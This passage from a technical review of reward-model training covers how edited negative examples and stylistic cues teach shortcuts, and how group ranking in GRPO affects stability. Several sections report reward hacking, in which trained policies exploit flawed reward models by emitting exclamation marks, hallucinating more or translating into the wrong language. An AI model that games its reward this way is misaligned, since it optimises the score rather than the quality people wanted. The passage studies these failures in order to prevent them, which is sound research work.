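They also found that scores can become too even. When they added a loss that trained the reward model to classify each video as pass or fail, its accuracy stayed at about 78%, but the average gap between passing and failing videos fell from 3.7 to 3.0. The generator trained against it scored 0.883 on human fidelity instead of 0.900, and its motion quality fell from 0.33 to 0.12, below the result without any ties.

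## How constructed negatives teach shortcuts

Constructed negatives can add new shortcuts to the training data, whereas ties can weaken existing ones. When a language model spoils good responses to make rejected ones, its edits may leave traces, such as a habitual phrase or an unrequested detail. A reward model can then lower its loss by detecting these traces instead of judging quality. ByteDance avoided constructed negatives when it built Seed1.5-VL's tiers, and *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* warns that reward models trained on such negatives often fail on other data.

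The three studies cited for this warning give strong evidence that reward models trained on edited negatives transfer badly, but weaker evidence about exactly what those models learn. Ordinary comparisons also contain shortcuts, but those shortcuts seldom predict the label as reliably as traces of editing do.

### Why the trace gains weight

Suppose a language model inserts an error into correct answers about winter and always works in the phrase "in fact". A simple reward model has two inputs, its own estimate of quality and the presence of the phrase:

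reward = a × quality − b × trace,

where quality and trace are each 0 or 1. Its estimate of quality is imperfect. It favours the better answer in 80% of pairs and the worse one in 20%. The phrase appears in the worse answer every time.

Without the phrase, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest at a quality weight of a = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With the phrase, the trace weight b grows faster than a from the start, because the first update raises b by 0.5 for every 0.3 it adds to a. The trace always predicts the label correctly, so raising b always lowers the loss, and b grows without limit. As b grows, the loss on every pair shrinks, and so does the gradient that trains a. The quality weight settles at 0.69, half its value without the phrase.

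A few exceptions change this. The table shows where the weights end up if the phrase sometimes appears in the better answer instead.

| Pairs in which the better answer has the phrase | Quality weight a | Trace weight b |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | no limit |
| 1% | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| 10% | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 0 |

With exceptions in 1% of pairs, the quality weight recovers fully, but the trace still counts more than three times as much as quality. The trace stops counting only when it appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses. Crome moves towards that balance by improving rejected responses as well as damaging chosen ones.

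When a policy trains against the reward model in the 1% row, correcting a false answer raises its reward by 1.39, while deleting "in fact" raises it by 4.60. A false answer without the phrase therefore scores higher (0) than a correct answer with it (−3.2). The policy gains most by omitting the phrase, whether or not its answers are true.

A policy that never writes "in fact" gains nothing this way, because the trace affects all its responses equally. The low quality weight in the 0% row can still harm it, because a correct answer then has only a 67% chance of beating a false one, compared with 80% without the trace. The worst traces are features that the policy also produces naturally, such as extra description.

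### Edited answers about images

POVID, a dataset of 17,000 pairs, closely matches the worked example. Each chosen response is an existing answer to a question about an image, and the rejected response is the same answer after GPT-4V has added mistakes. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on POVID, RLHF-V and VLFeedback. In RLHF-V, people corrected the mistakes in a model's responses, so the edited response is the chosen one. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V ranked responses from 12 models without editing them.

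The team tested each reward model on held-out pairs from all three datasets. The figures are accuracies in per cent. Training started from two vision-language models, LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6.

| Base model | Training data | POVID | RLHF-V | VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | POVID | 99 | 24 | 56 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | RLHF-V | 12 | 86 | 52 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | VLFeedback | 61 | 54 | 81 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | POVID | 99 | 34 | 59 |
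| LLaVA 1.6 | POVID and RLHF-V | 97 | 68 | 63 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | VLFeedback | 76 | 53 | 82 |

A reward model that had learned nothing transferable would score about 50% on the other datasets. The POVID models scored far below that on RLHF-V, where the edited response is the better one, and the RLHF-V model scored only 12% on POVID. These models had learned preferences that were usually wrong on the other dataset. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the POVID models recognise the original response and score it higher, while the RLHF-V model does the same for the improved one. Training on both datasets mostly removed the reversal, as the worked example predicts, although accuracy on VLFeedback stayed low.

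Length could explain part of the reversal. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same datasets, found that the chosen response was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to prefer short answers would get about 32% of RLHF-V right, close to the 24% and 34% in the table. A model that learned from RLHF-V to prefer long answers would get about 32% of POVID right. The actual figure was 12%, so that model must have used other cues as well.

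Amirloo and colleagues then used the reward models for reinforcement learning. With the POVID reward model, the policy's responses collapsed under both PPO and RLOO. With the VLFeedback reward model, training was stable but did not reliably beat DPO. The POVID model had scored 99% on held-out examples from its own dataset, so this is direct evidence that a reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still be useless for reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't prove that the editing caused the collapse, because VLFeedback is also more varied and almost five times as large.

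The same kind of negative worked much better in DPO. The team took 5,000 VLFeedback pairs and replaced each rejected response with a corrupted copy of the chosen one. The policy's score rose from 3.00 to 3.33 on MMHalBench-V, which measures how well answers match the image, and its helpfulness score on LLaVABench-in-the-Wild rose from 83.1 to 86.7. But its score on MM-Vet, a broader test of visual skills, fell from 43.2 to 38.0. The negatives probably worked better in DPO because it learns from a fixed set of pairs, while a reward model must also judge new responses throughout training. Most of those responses contain no edits, so a reward model that has learned to detect edits gives little useful signal about them.

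### Reward models that ignore the image

Li and colleagues tested whether a reward model needs the image. Starting from the vision-language model InternVL2-8B, they trained one set of reward models normally and another on only the questions and responses. The figures are percentage accuracies on held-out pairs from the training dataset.

| Dataset | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| POVID | 100.0 | 99.5 |
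| RLHF-V | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 85.4 |

Some of the text-only accuracy is legitimate, because one can often tell without the image that an answer is unclear, incomplete or implausible. But the mistakes in POVID concern what the image shows, and a model that never sees it should not find them 99.5% of the time unless the wording reveals them. Li and colleagues found one such clue in GPT-4V's edits, which often added descriptive details unrelated to the question. When they slightly changed the wording of one pair, both kinds of reward model failed to prefer the right response.

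The normally trained reward models were much less accurate on the other two datasets, averaging 68.1% compared with 91.4% on data from the training source. The POVID model's accuracy fell as low as 47.8%. Even that is well above the 24% and 34% that Amirloo and colleagues measured on RLHF-V, so a complete reversal is not inevitable.

The normally trained models also tended to fail where the text-only models failed. On average, their accuracy on new data was 39.5 points lower on pairs the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. Some of this gap must come from pairs that are hard for any model, but the gap still suggests that the models had relied heavily on text even though they were also given the images.

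The third study that ByteDance cites, *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), classes POVID among methods that construct pairs by rules of thumb, and proposes FeedQuill as an alternative to editing. FeedQuill samples several descriptions of an image from a model, splits each one into small statements, and has other vision-language models check every statement against the image. The share of correct statements gives one preference signal, and the number of statements gives another, so that a description can't win just by being short. Since nobody edits the responses, the pairs contain no trace of editing.

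Ye and colleagues trained a reward model on these pairs and used it with PPO, which reduced hallucinations on one benchmark by 40.5% in relative terms. That figure covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much avoiding edits contributed. ByteDance used FeedQuill to produce preference pairs for image descriptions, alongside the tiers it built from problems with known answers.

### Perturbed videos of robots

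Robot datasets contain few failures, because developers usually keep only successful demonstrations. Some reward models therefore learn from failures made by shuffling or otherwise altering videos of successful runs. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that such videos cannot faithfully represent the failures of a real robot, whose mistakes follow from its own earlier actions. They call on robotics groups to release recordings of failed and unsafe runs.

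ReWind, one of the reward models tested, learns to give frame t of a successful video with T frames a reward of t/T, and every frame of an altered video a reward of 0. If the alteration shuffles the frames, the model can tell altered videos from successful ones by checking whether each frame follows naturally from the last. A robot that spills nuts beside the plate moves smoothly from start to finish, so this check would miss the failure. This explanation of ReWind's errors is an inference, but it fits one of the paper's examples, in which ReWind kept raising the reward while a robot poured nuts outside the plate.

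Tian and colleagues compared ReWind with two other reward models, GVL and Dopamine, on real robot videos that people had scored. GVL prompts GPT-5 to judge the frames, and Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. The evaluation covered 723 tasks, each with two to six attempts. The models ordered 72 to 77% of pairs the same way people did on pick-and-place tasks. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was in the low to mid 60s for turning objects and for pouring, and between 52 and 62% for using tools.

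All three models got worse on the harder tasks, but only ReWind had been trained on perturbed runs, so the decline doesn't show that perturbed negatives are worse than the alternatives. Tian and colleagues say that GVL and Dopamine also lacked enough examples of real failures, but that is a different problem from training on misleading substitutes for them. The tool-use results also come from only 47 tasks.

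The team then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions alone made little difference, but adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10%, but only after the team also included frame-by-frame rewards for the failed runs. The experiment put these failures in a prompt and did not train a reward model on them.

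Some artificial failures are harder to recognise than a shuffled video. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that mistakes scripted in a simulator worked nearly as well as mistakes staged on the robot. The simulated robot moved continuously while failing the task, so a model could not have identified these failures just by detecting breaks in the video.

### Shortcuts in ordinary comparisons

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for shortcuts in the data behind the Skywork reward models. They examined length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness in responses. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response used a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. The collection combines several datasets, including some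 constructed pairs, so these figures describe a typical mixture rather than purely natural data.

To test how reward models respond to these features, the team had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. Rewriting could introduce other changes, so they had GPT-4o rewrite each exaggerated version again to reverse the exaggeration, then compared the two rewrites. This way, both responses in a test pair were GPT-4o rewrites. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair.

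Four reward models trained on the Skywork data preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, their preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and for jargon and vagueness in more than half. The strong preference for lists was mostly harmless because people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases.

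A 54.4% imbalance can lead to so many wrong choices about jargon because, when two responses differ only in jargon, even a tiny weight on jargon decides the comparison. In a reward model with jargon as its only input, a 54.4% imbalance gives a reward gap of log(0.544/0.456) = 0.18, and the model scores the response with jargon higher every time. These preference rates therefore show the direction of a bias but not how much a policy could gain from it, which depends on the size of the gap.

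The team also tested three commercial language models as judges. The models chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who used such a judge to label natural responses would add this bias to the data even without editing any of them.

### How the two sources compare

Text-only accuracy, a rough way to compare the two sources, was 99.5% on POVID and 85.4% on VLFeedback, whose responses were unedited. If the text-only cues were a single feature, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest at a reward gap of 5.3 for POVID and 1.8 for VLFeedback. The difference probably understates how much more misleading POVID's cues are, since some of the VLFeedback cues reflect real quality.

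In the transfer results, reward models trained on VLFeedback did little better than chance on RLHF-V, at 53 and 54%, but they did not reverse the preference. This also suggests that constructed negatives like POVID's add a stronger shortcut than ordinary comparisons do. The same may not be true of all editing, because people did the editing for RLHF-V, and its text-only accuracy was about the same as VLFeedback's.

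### Correcting a shortcut with more edited responses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases with constructed negatives. They took pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add that feature to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and ordinary comparisons from a public chatbot site.

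Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and the average difference between the models' preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement was uneven:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

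With 100 test pairs per feature, the three smaller changes could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had favoured lists no more than people did, and flattery less than people did. Every added pair penalised the feature, so training pushed its weight down even where it was already low enough. Ties between responses with and without the feature would instead push the weight towards zero, which would also be wrong for lists, since people like them.

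The reward models could also learn from the new pairs to penalize signs of GPT-4o's rewriting, because the rewritten response always lost. The team's test would not reveal this, since GPT-4o had rewritten both responses in each test pair. The steady RewardBench score is some reassurance, but the team didn't train a policy against the corrected reward models.

### Giving less weight to pairs that text alone explains

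Li and colleagues changed the weight of each training pair instead of adding new ones. They trained a normal reward model and a text-only one side by side, and multiplied the normal model's loss on each pair by

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + normal loss).

Suppose the normal model's loss on a pair is 0.31. The weight is 0.14 if the text-only model orders the pair easily, with a loss of 0.05, and 0.87 if it gets the order badly wrong, with a loss of 2.13. Training therefore concentrates on pairs for which the image matters. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so using the reward model takes no extra compute.

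Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training source fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the other datasets. Li and colleagues also ran a best-of-64 test on answers from InternVL2-8B. GPT-4o judged the results on three benchmarks, where higher scores are better.

| Training data | Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
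|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No selection) | – | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | Normal | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback | Reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | Normal | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID | Reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | Normal | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V | Reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Selecting answers with a normal reward model sometimes gave worse results than not selecting. The POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7 points, and the RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5. Reweighting eliminated both losses and improved every other result, though some gains were small. The reweighted models also held up better as the number of candidates grew. Li and colleagues did not use them to train a policy.

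Reweighting can't add contrasts that the data lacks. In the worked example with no exceptions, the trace weight would keep growing however the pairs were weighted, because no pair contradicts the trace. The method also works only if hiding part of the input exposes the shortcut. For written answers, a developer could hide the prompt, but a model that sees only the response can still recognise many false statements, so the method would also reduce the weight of some useful pairs.

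### Checking constructed pairs before using them

Developers can look for traces of these shortcuts before they train a policy. The easiest check is a classifier that is given only the response. Li and colleagues' text-only model is similar, but it also receives the question, without the image. ByteDance applied the same idea to problems with checkable answers and removed those that a model could solve from the text or a caption without the image.

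These examples suggest extending the check to text with a classifier that sees neither the prompt nor the other response. High accuracy would not prove that editing left a trace, because the classifier might simply recognize false statements, and "the Earth is further from the Sun in winter" is false whatever the question was. If the same classifier does much better on constructed pairs than on ordinary pairs for the same prompts, the editing has probably left a trace. On RRM's balanced pairs, its accuracy should be 50%.

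Amirloo et al. and Li et al. both found that testing a reward model on pairs made by a different method from its training pairs is more informative than testing it on pairs made the same way. The test should include pairs in which the edited response is better. A model that has learned little of use will score near 50% on these pairs, while one that has learned to reject edits will score well below that.

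Matching the length of the two responses is worthwhile but not enough. When Li and colleagues balanced length in their test sets, text-only accuracy fell only slightly. ByteDance filtered responses by length, wording and meaning before sending them to annotators. To match style, a developer could pass both responses through the same editor, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for their test pairs. By inference, the same method could work for training pairs, but only if the editing preserved the difference in quality.

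Finally, a developer can sample negatives from the current policy, so that they contain the mistakes the reward model will have to judge. Amirloo and colleagues do this with bias-driven hallucination sampling, which hides almost all of the image and asks the policy to complete sentences from a good answer. The policy fills the gaps with guesses about what such images usually show. If the result is too similar in meaning to the original, the method samples again.

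With 5,000 questions from POVID, DPO on these negatives scored 86.3 on LLaVABench-in-the-Wild, compared with 81.9 for DPO on GPT-4V's edits. It scored lower on MMHalBench-V, at 2.71 against 2.93, but reached 2.99 when the policy generated new negatives during training. Amirloo and colleagues did not train a reward model on these negatives. The chosen answers still came from the original dataset, so a reward model could learn to recognise the policy's writing and score it lower. Drawing both responses from the policy and having a person or a reliable checker choose between them should prevent this.

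## Ranking several responses together during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a policy often generates several responses to each prompt. A reward model can compare these responses instead of scoring each one alone. Several teams report that this makes training more stable and reward hacking less likely.

They claim that ranked data trains a better reward model and, separately, that ranking responses during reinforcement learning limits the harm a bad reward model can do. A team could adopt either practice without the other.

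### GRPO and one inflated score

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and then reinforces responses that beat the prediction. GRPO does without this network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the benchmark, as in SoliReward's video training:

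advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages. The overall scale of Bradley-Terry rewards and their lack of a fixed zero therefore don't matter here, but the relative spacing of the rewards within a group still does.

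The table shows the advantages of the four answers about winter, both when the reward model scores them sensibly and when it wrongly gives the false answer D a score of 10. The last two columns replace the rewards with ranks (4 for the best, 1 for the worst) before applying the same formula.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if D scores 10 | Advantage from ranks | From ranks if D scores 10 |
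|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full explanation) | 4 | 1.07 | −0.32 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| B (correct sentence) | 3 | 0.36 | −0.66 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| C (same as B, reworded) | 2.8 | 0.21 | −0.73 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| D (false) | 0.2 | −1.64 | 1.71 | −1.34 | 1.34 |

D's inflated score changes every advantage in the group. D becomes the only response that training reinforces, and all three correct answers become less likely. Raising D's score further would barely raise its advantage, which cannot exceed √(G − 1) for a group of G responses, or 1.73 for a group of four. But if D scored 1,000, A, B and C would all get advantages of about −0.58, and the reward model's correct ordering of them would be lost.

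With ranks, A keeps a positive advantage. D still comes first because ranks can't correct a wrong order, and training pushes C down harder than it would with the raw scores. Ranks protect best against an inflated score that doesn't change the order. If the reward model gave A a score of 10 instead of 4, the ordinary advantages of B and C would turn negative, but the ranks would stay the same.

### A reward model that reads all the candidates

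In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that scores all candidate responses in one pass. It starts from Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The input is a prompt with its image or video, followed by all the responses, separated by a special marker. At the last token of each response, a small two-layer network turns the model's internal state into a score.

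The model processes the four responses from left to right, so each response's score can depend on the responses before it but not on those after it. The team shuffled the responses during training to prevent position bias.

Training uses the best-of-list loss, a version of the Plackett-Luce loss that depends only on which response is best. The full Plackett-Luce loss averaged 63.8% accuracy on six benchmarks, slightly below the best-of-list loss at 64.8%. Most of the difference came from one benchmark, and the full Plackett-Luce loss scored higher on both video benchmarks.

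Reading the candidates together saves a lot of computation when the prompt is long. For four responses to a video, one joint pass took about a quarter as long as four separate passes, because the model processed the video only once.

The effect of joint scoring on accuracy depended on the base model. With the same 73,000 training examples, joint scoring averaged 64.8% and single-response scoring 54.0% when both started from Molmo2-4B. When both started from Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and the single-response model scored higher on three of the four image benchmarks.

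### Policies trained with joint and separate scores

Yang and colleagues then used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with four responses per prompt. With the joint reward model, the policy's win rate on WildVision, a benchmark of real user requests, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and its score on LLaVA-Bench rose from 92.4 to 97.0. The best policy trained with a single-response reward model reached 55.8% on WildVision and 91.6 on LLaVA-Bench. GPT-4 was the judge on both benchmarks.

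The team tried four configurations with the single-response reward model. In some, they trained all of the policy's language weights, and in others they trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights whose size depends on its rank.

| Reward model | Weights trained | Learning rate (millionths) | KL weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | All | 10 | 0.05 | WildVision 60.2% |
| Single | Adapter, rank 32 | 5 | 0.02 | WildVision 55.8% |
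| Single | Adapter, rank 64 | 5 | 0.02 | Repeated exclamation marks on every input |
| Single | All | 5 | 0.02 | Hallucination rate up from 39.6% to 52.1% |
| Single | All | 1 | 0.5 | WildVision 53.4%, hallucination rate 38.5% |

Yang and colleagues count the third and fourth rows as reward hacking. They conclude that scoring responses in isolation makes GRPO unstable and that joint scoring avoids the problem.

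The tuning was not equal, but it is hard to say which reward model it favoured. The single-response model had four runs, and the paper describes only one for the joint model. However, none of the four used the joint run's settings. Both failed runs had a KL weight of 0.02, less than half the joint run's, and the only run with a stronger penalty also had a tenth of the joint run's learning rate. But the joint run's higher learning rate should have made it less stable. A single-response run with the same settings as the joint run would have been a simple check.

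Reward model quality is a more serious confound. On Molmo2-4B, the single-response method was about 11 points less accurate, so its policies may have failed because the reward model was poor, not because it scored one response at a time. Qwen3-VL-4B would have been a fairer base for the comparison because the two methods were nearly equal there, but the team trained no policies with those reward models.

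Yang and colleagues attribute the stability to a comparative signal. But GRPO turns separate scores into relative ones anyway, so the joint model's advantage would have to come from more accurate differences within each group. They also point out that the joint model's average reward on validation prompts rose steadily, while the single-response model's stayed flat. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the best-of-list loss constrains only the differences between scores, not their average.

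### Ranking translations in groups

In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a joint reward model for machine translation. The model reads a source text and up to four translations, writes a comparison, ranks the translations and gives each a score that agrees with the ranking. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 18,800 groups of Chinese-English translations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had ranked, then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each pair it put in the right order.

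The motivation was that language models give too many perfect scores when they judge one translation at a time. In one example, a Chinese sign offers meals at 75% of the normal price. DeepSeek-R1 gave the wrong translation, "All menu items are 75% off today", 10 out of 10 when it saw it alone, but only 1 when it also saw a translation that said "25% off". GRPO learns from score differences within a group, so it can't learn from a group in which every translation gets 10.

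The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge ordered correctly. The challenge set pairs an expert's translation of idioms, slang and technical terms with a model's.

| Judge | Held-out pairs | Average of six outside tests | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one at a time | 70.3 | 56.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, together | – | 70.1 | 88.9 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 82.6 | 62.1 | 58.8 |
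| Generative reward model, one at a time | 64.3 | 48.6 | 38.4 |
| GRRM | 83.2 | 64.4 | 73.9 |

Judging translations together helped most on the hardest texts. But a wrongly predicted tie counts as an error in this test, so some of the low accuracies come from identical scores rather than a preference for the worse translation.

The team then trained a translation policy with GRPO against several rewards. The figures are scores out of 100 from gpt-oss-120b, an open language model that compared each translation with a human reference. The last column covers the challenge set.

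| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages | English to Chinese, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before GRPO) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 74.3 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 81.9 |
| Bradley-Terry | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Generative, one at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 | 46.4 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 84.4 |

The policies trained with the Bradley-Terry model and the one-at-a-time generative model tended to write in English when the prompt asked for another language. Those reward models had not penalised fluent translations into the wrong language. With the generative model, the learned reward rose almost to its maximum early in training while translation into other languages collapsed, which is clear evidence of reward hacking.

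Scoring one response at a time doesn't always lead to this. BLEURT, an older automatic metric, also scores translations separately, but the policy trained with it did almost as well as GRRM's on ordinary texts. BLEURT compares each translation with a human reference, which probably makes a translation into the wrong language easy to detect.

The starting policy mattered too. The policy in the table reasons before it translates, and the team had fine-tuned it only on Chinese and English. They repeated the experiment with a policy that translates directly and had already been trained on ten languages. The Bradley-Terry model then did about as well as GRRM, scoring 85.4 against 85.2 from English to Chinese and 78.2 against 78.9 for the other seven languages. With the one-at-a-time generative model, the score on those seven languages still collapsed, to 7.1. The Bradley-Terry model accepts translations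 in the wrong language, but a policy that rarely produces them may never learn to exploit this.

### Ranked data without ranked rewards

The Bradley-Terry baseline in *GRRM* learned from pairs drawn from the same Gemini-labelled data as GRRM, and its held-out accuracy was within a percentage point of GRRM's. The first policy still exploited it, so ranked training data was not enough to prevent hacking. The difference must have come from how GRRM judges new responses.

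Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, GRRM both compares responses and reasons in writing. Yang and colleagues also tested two existing translation metrics that compare responses without written reasoning. These metrics scored about 66% on the challenge set, between the Bradley-Terry model's 58.8% and GRRM's 73.9%. This suggests that comparison and written reasoning both help, although the metrics also had different training data from GRRM. The team did not use these metrics to train policies.

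*You Only Judge Once* provides little support for the claim about data. About 35% of its training examples contained rankings of more than two responses, but the Plackett-Luce test suggests that the order below the top response added nothing. The team also did not train a joint model on pairs alone.

### Ranks and anchors with an ordinary reward model

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) test the second claim more directly by keeping the same reward model but replacing its scores with ranks. The best response in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using groups of eight responses. When GPT-5 compared the 8-billion-parameter policies at the same training step, it preferred GOPO's summaries to GRPO's 52 to 61% of the time and its chat responses 46 to 59% of the time.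 GOPO also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. However, in a group of eight, GOPO's advantages have an average square of 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, which has roughly the effect of a 30% higher learning rate. Choi and colleagues note that GOPO's policies also moved away from their starting point faster, so comparing the two methods at the same step favors GOPO. The validation rewards came from the same reward model as the training rewards, so they can't reveal reward hacking. Plotting a gold score against KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, would have been a better test.

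*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases each response's reward on how many pairwise comparisons it wins. A generative reward model compares the response either with the others in its group or with anchors, a fixed set of responses from a reference policy. These anchors are complete answers, unlike the quality thresholds that Fang and colleagues used to fix the reward scale. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% when the reward was the probability of beating one reference response, 38.7% when it was wins over the group, and 39.4% when it was wins over eight anchors. Taking a majority of eight votes for each anchor comparison raised the win rate to 41.3%. Extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain, because with a smaller reward model and the same number of comparisons, the probability method reached 32.8%, while either kind of win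 count reached about 36%. The reward models learned from binary labels, so the improvement came from how reinforcement learning used their outputs. But Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one that did best on validation prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. This would hide any later decline, so the results don't show that win counts prevent reward hacking.

ByteDance's Pairwise-RL rewards a response for its estimated chance of beating a reference answer. That chance cannot exceed 1, which should discourage further exaggeration once a response is clearly ahead. Xu and colleagues add that this ceiling shifts learning towards prompts on which the policy is still level with the reference. They report that the policy could move a relatively large KL distance without reward hacking, but their only evidence is final scores. The ceiling's protection also depends on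 the RL algorithm. Suppose four responses lead the reference by 4, 5, 6 and 7 in Bradley-Terry terms. Their chances of winning range only from 0.982 to 0.999, so the differences between them have little effect under PPO, which Pairwise-RL uses. GRPO would divide by the group's tiny standard deviation and give the responses advantages from −1.64 to 0.91, which removes most of the ceiling's effect within the group.

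### Rewarding the best of a poor group

Ranks discard how much better one response is than another. Suppose a policy attempts a hard problem four times and gets it right once, and the reward model scores the attempts 1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. With these scores, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.6. With ranks instead, the best wrong answer gets an advantage of 0.45, so training reinforces it. Without ties, training on ranks always reinforces the upper half of an even-sized group, even when only one response is correct.

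If all four responses are wrong, ranking still rewards the least bad one. Ordinary GRPO can do the same, since scores of −5.0, −5.1, −5.2 and −5.3 give the same advantages as ranks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of GRRM and suggest adding a measure of absolute quality. The problem would be serious if a policy learned to write every response in the wrong language, because the group would contain no response in the right language for comparison.

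Anchors partly solve this problem. If no response beats any anchor, all the responses get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group, which is better than learning from the least bad failure. But if only one of eight responses beats a single anchor, perhaps by luck, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had beaten all eight anchors. Without dividing by the standard deviation, a step Yang and colleagues left out when they trained GRRM itself, that single win would have an eighth of the effect of eight wins.
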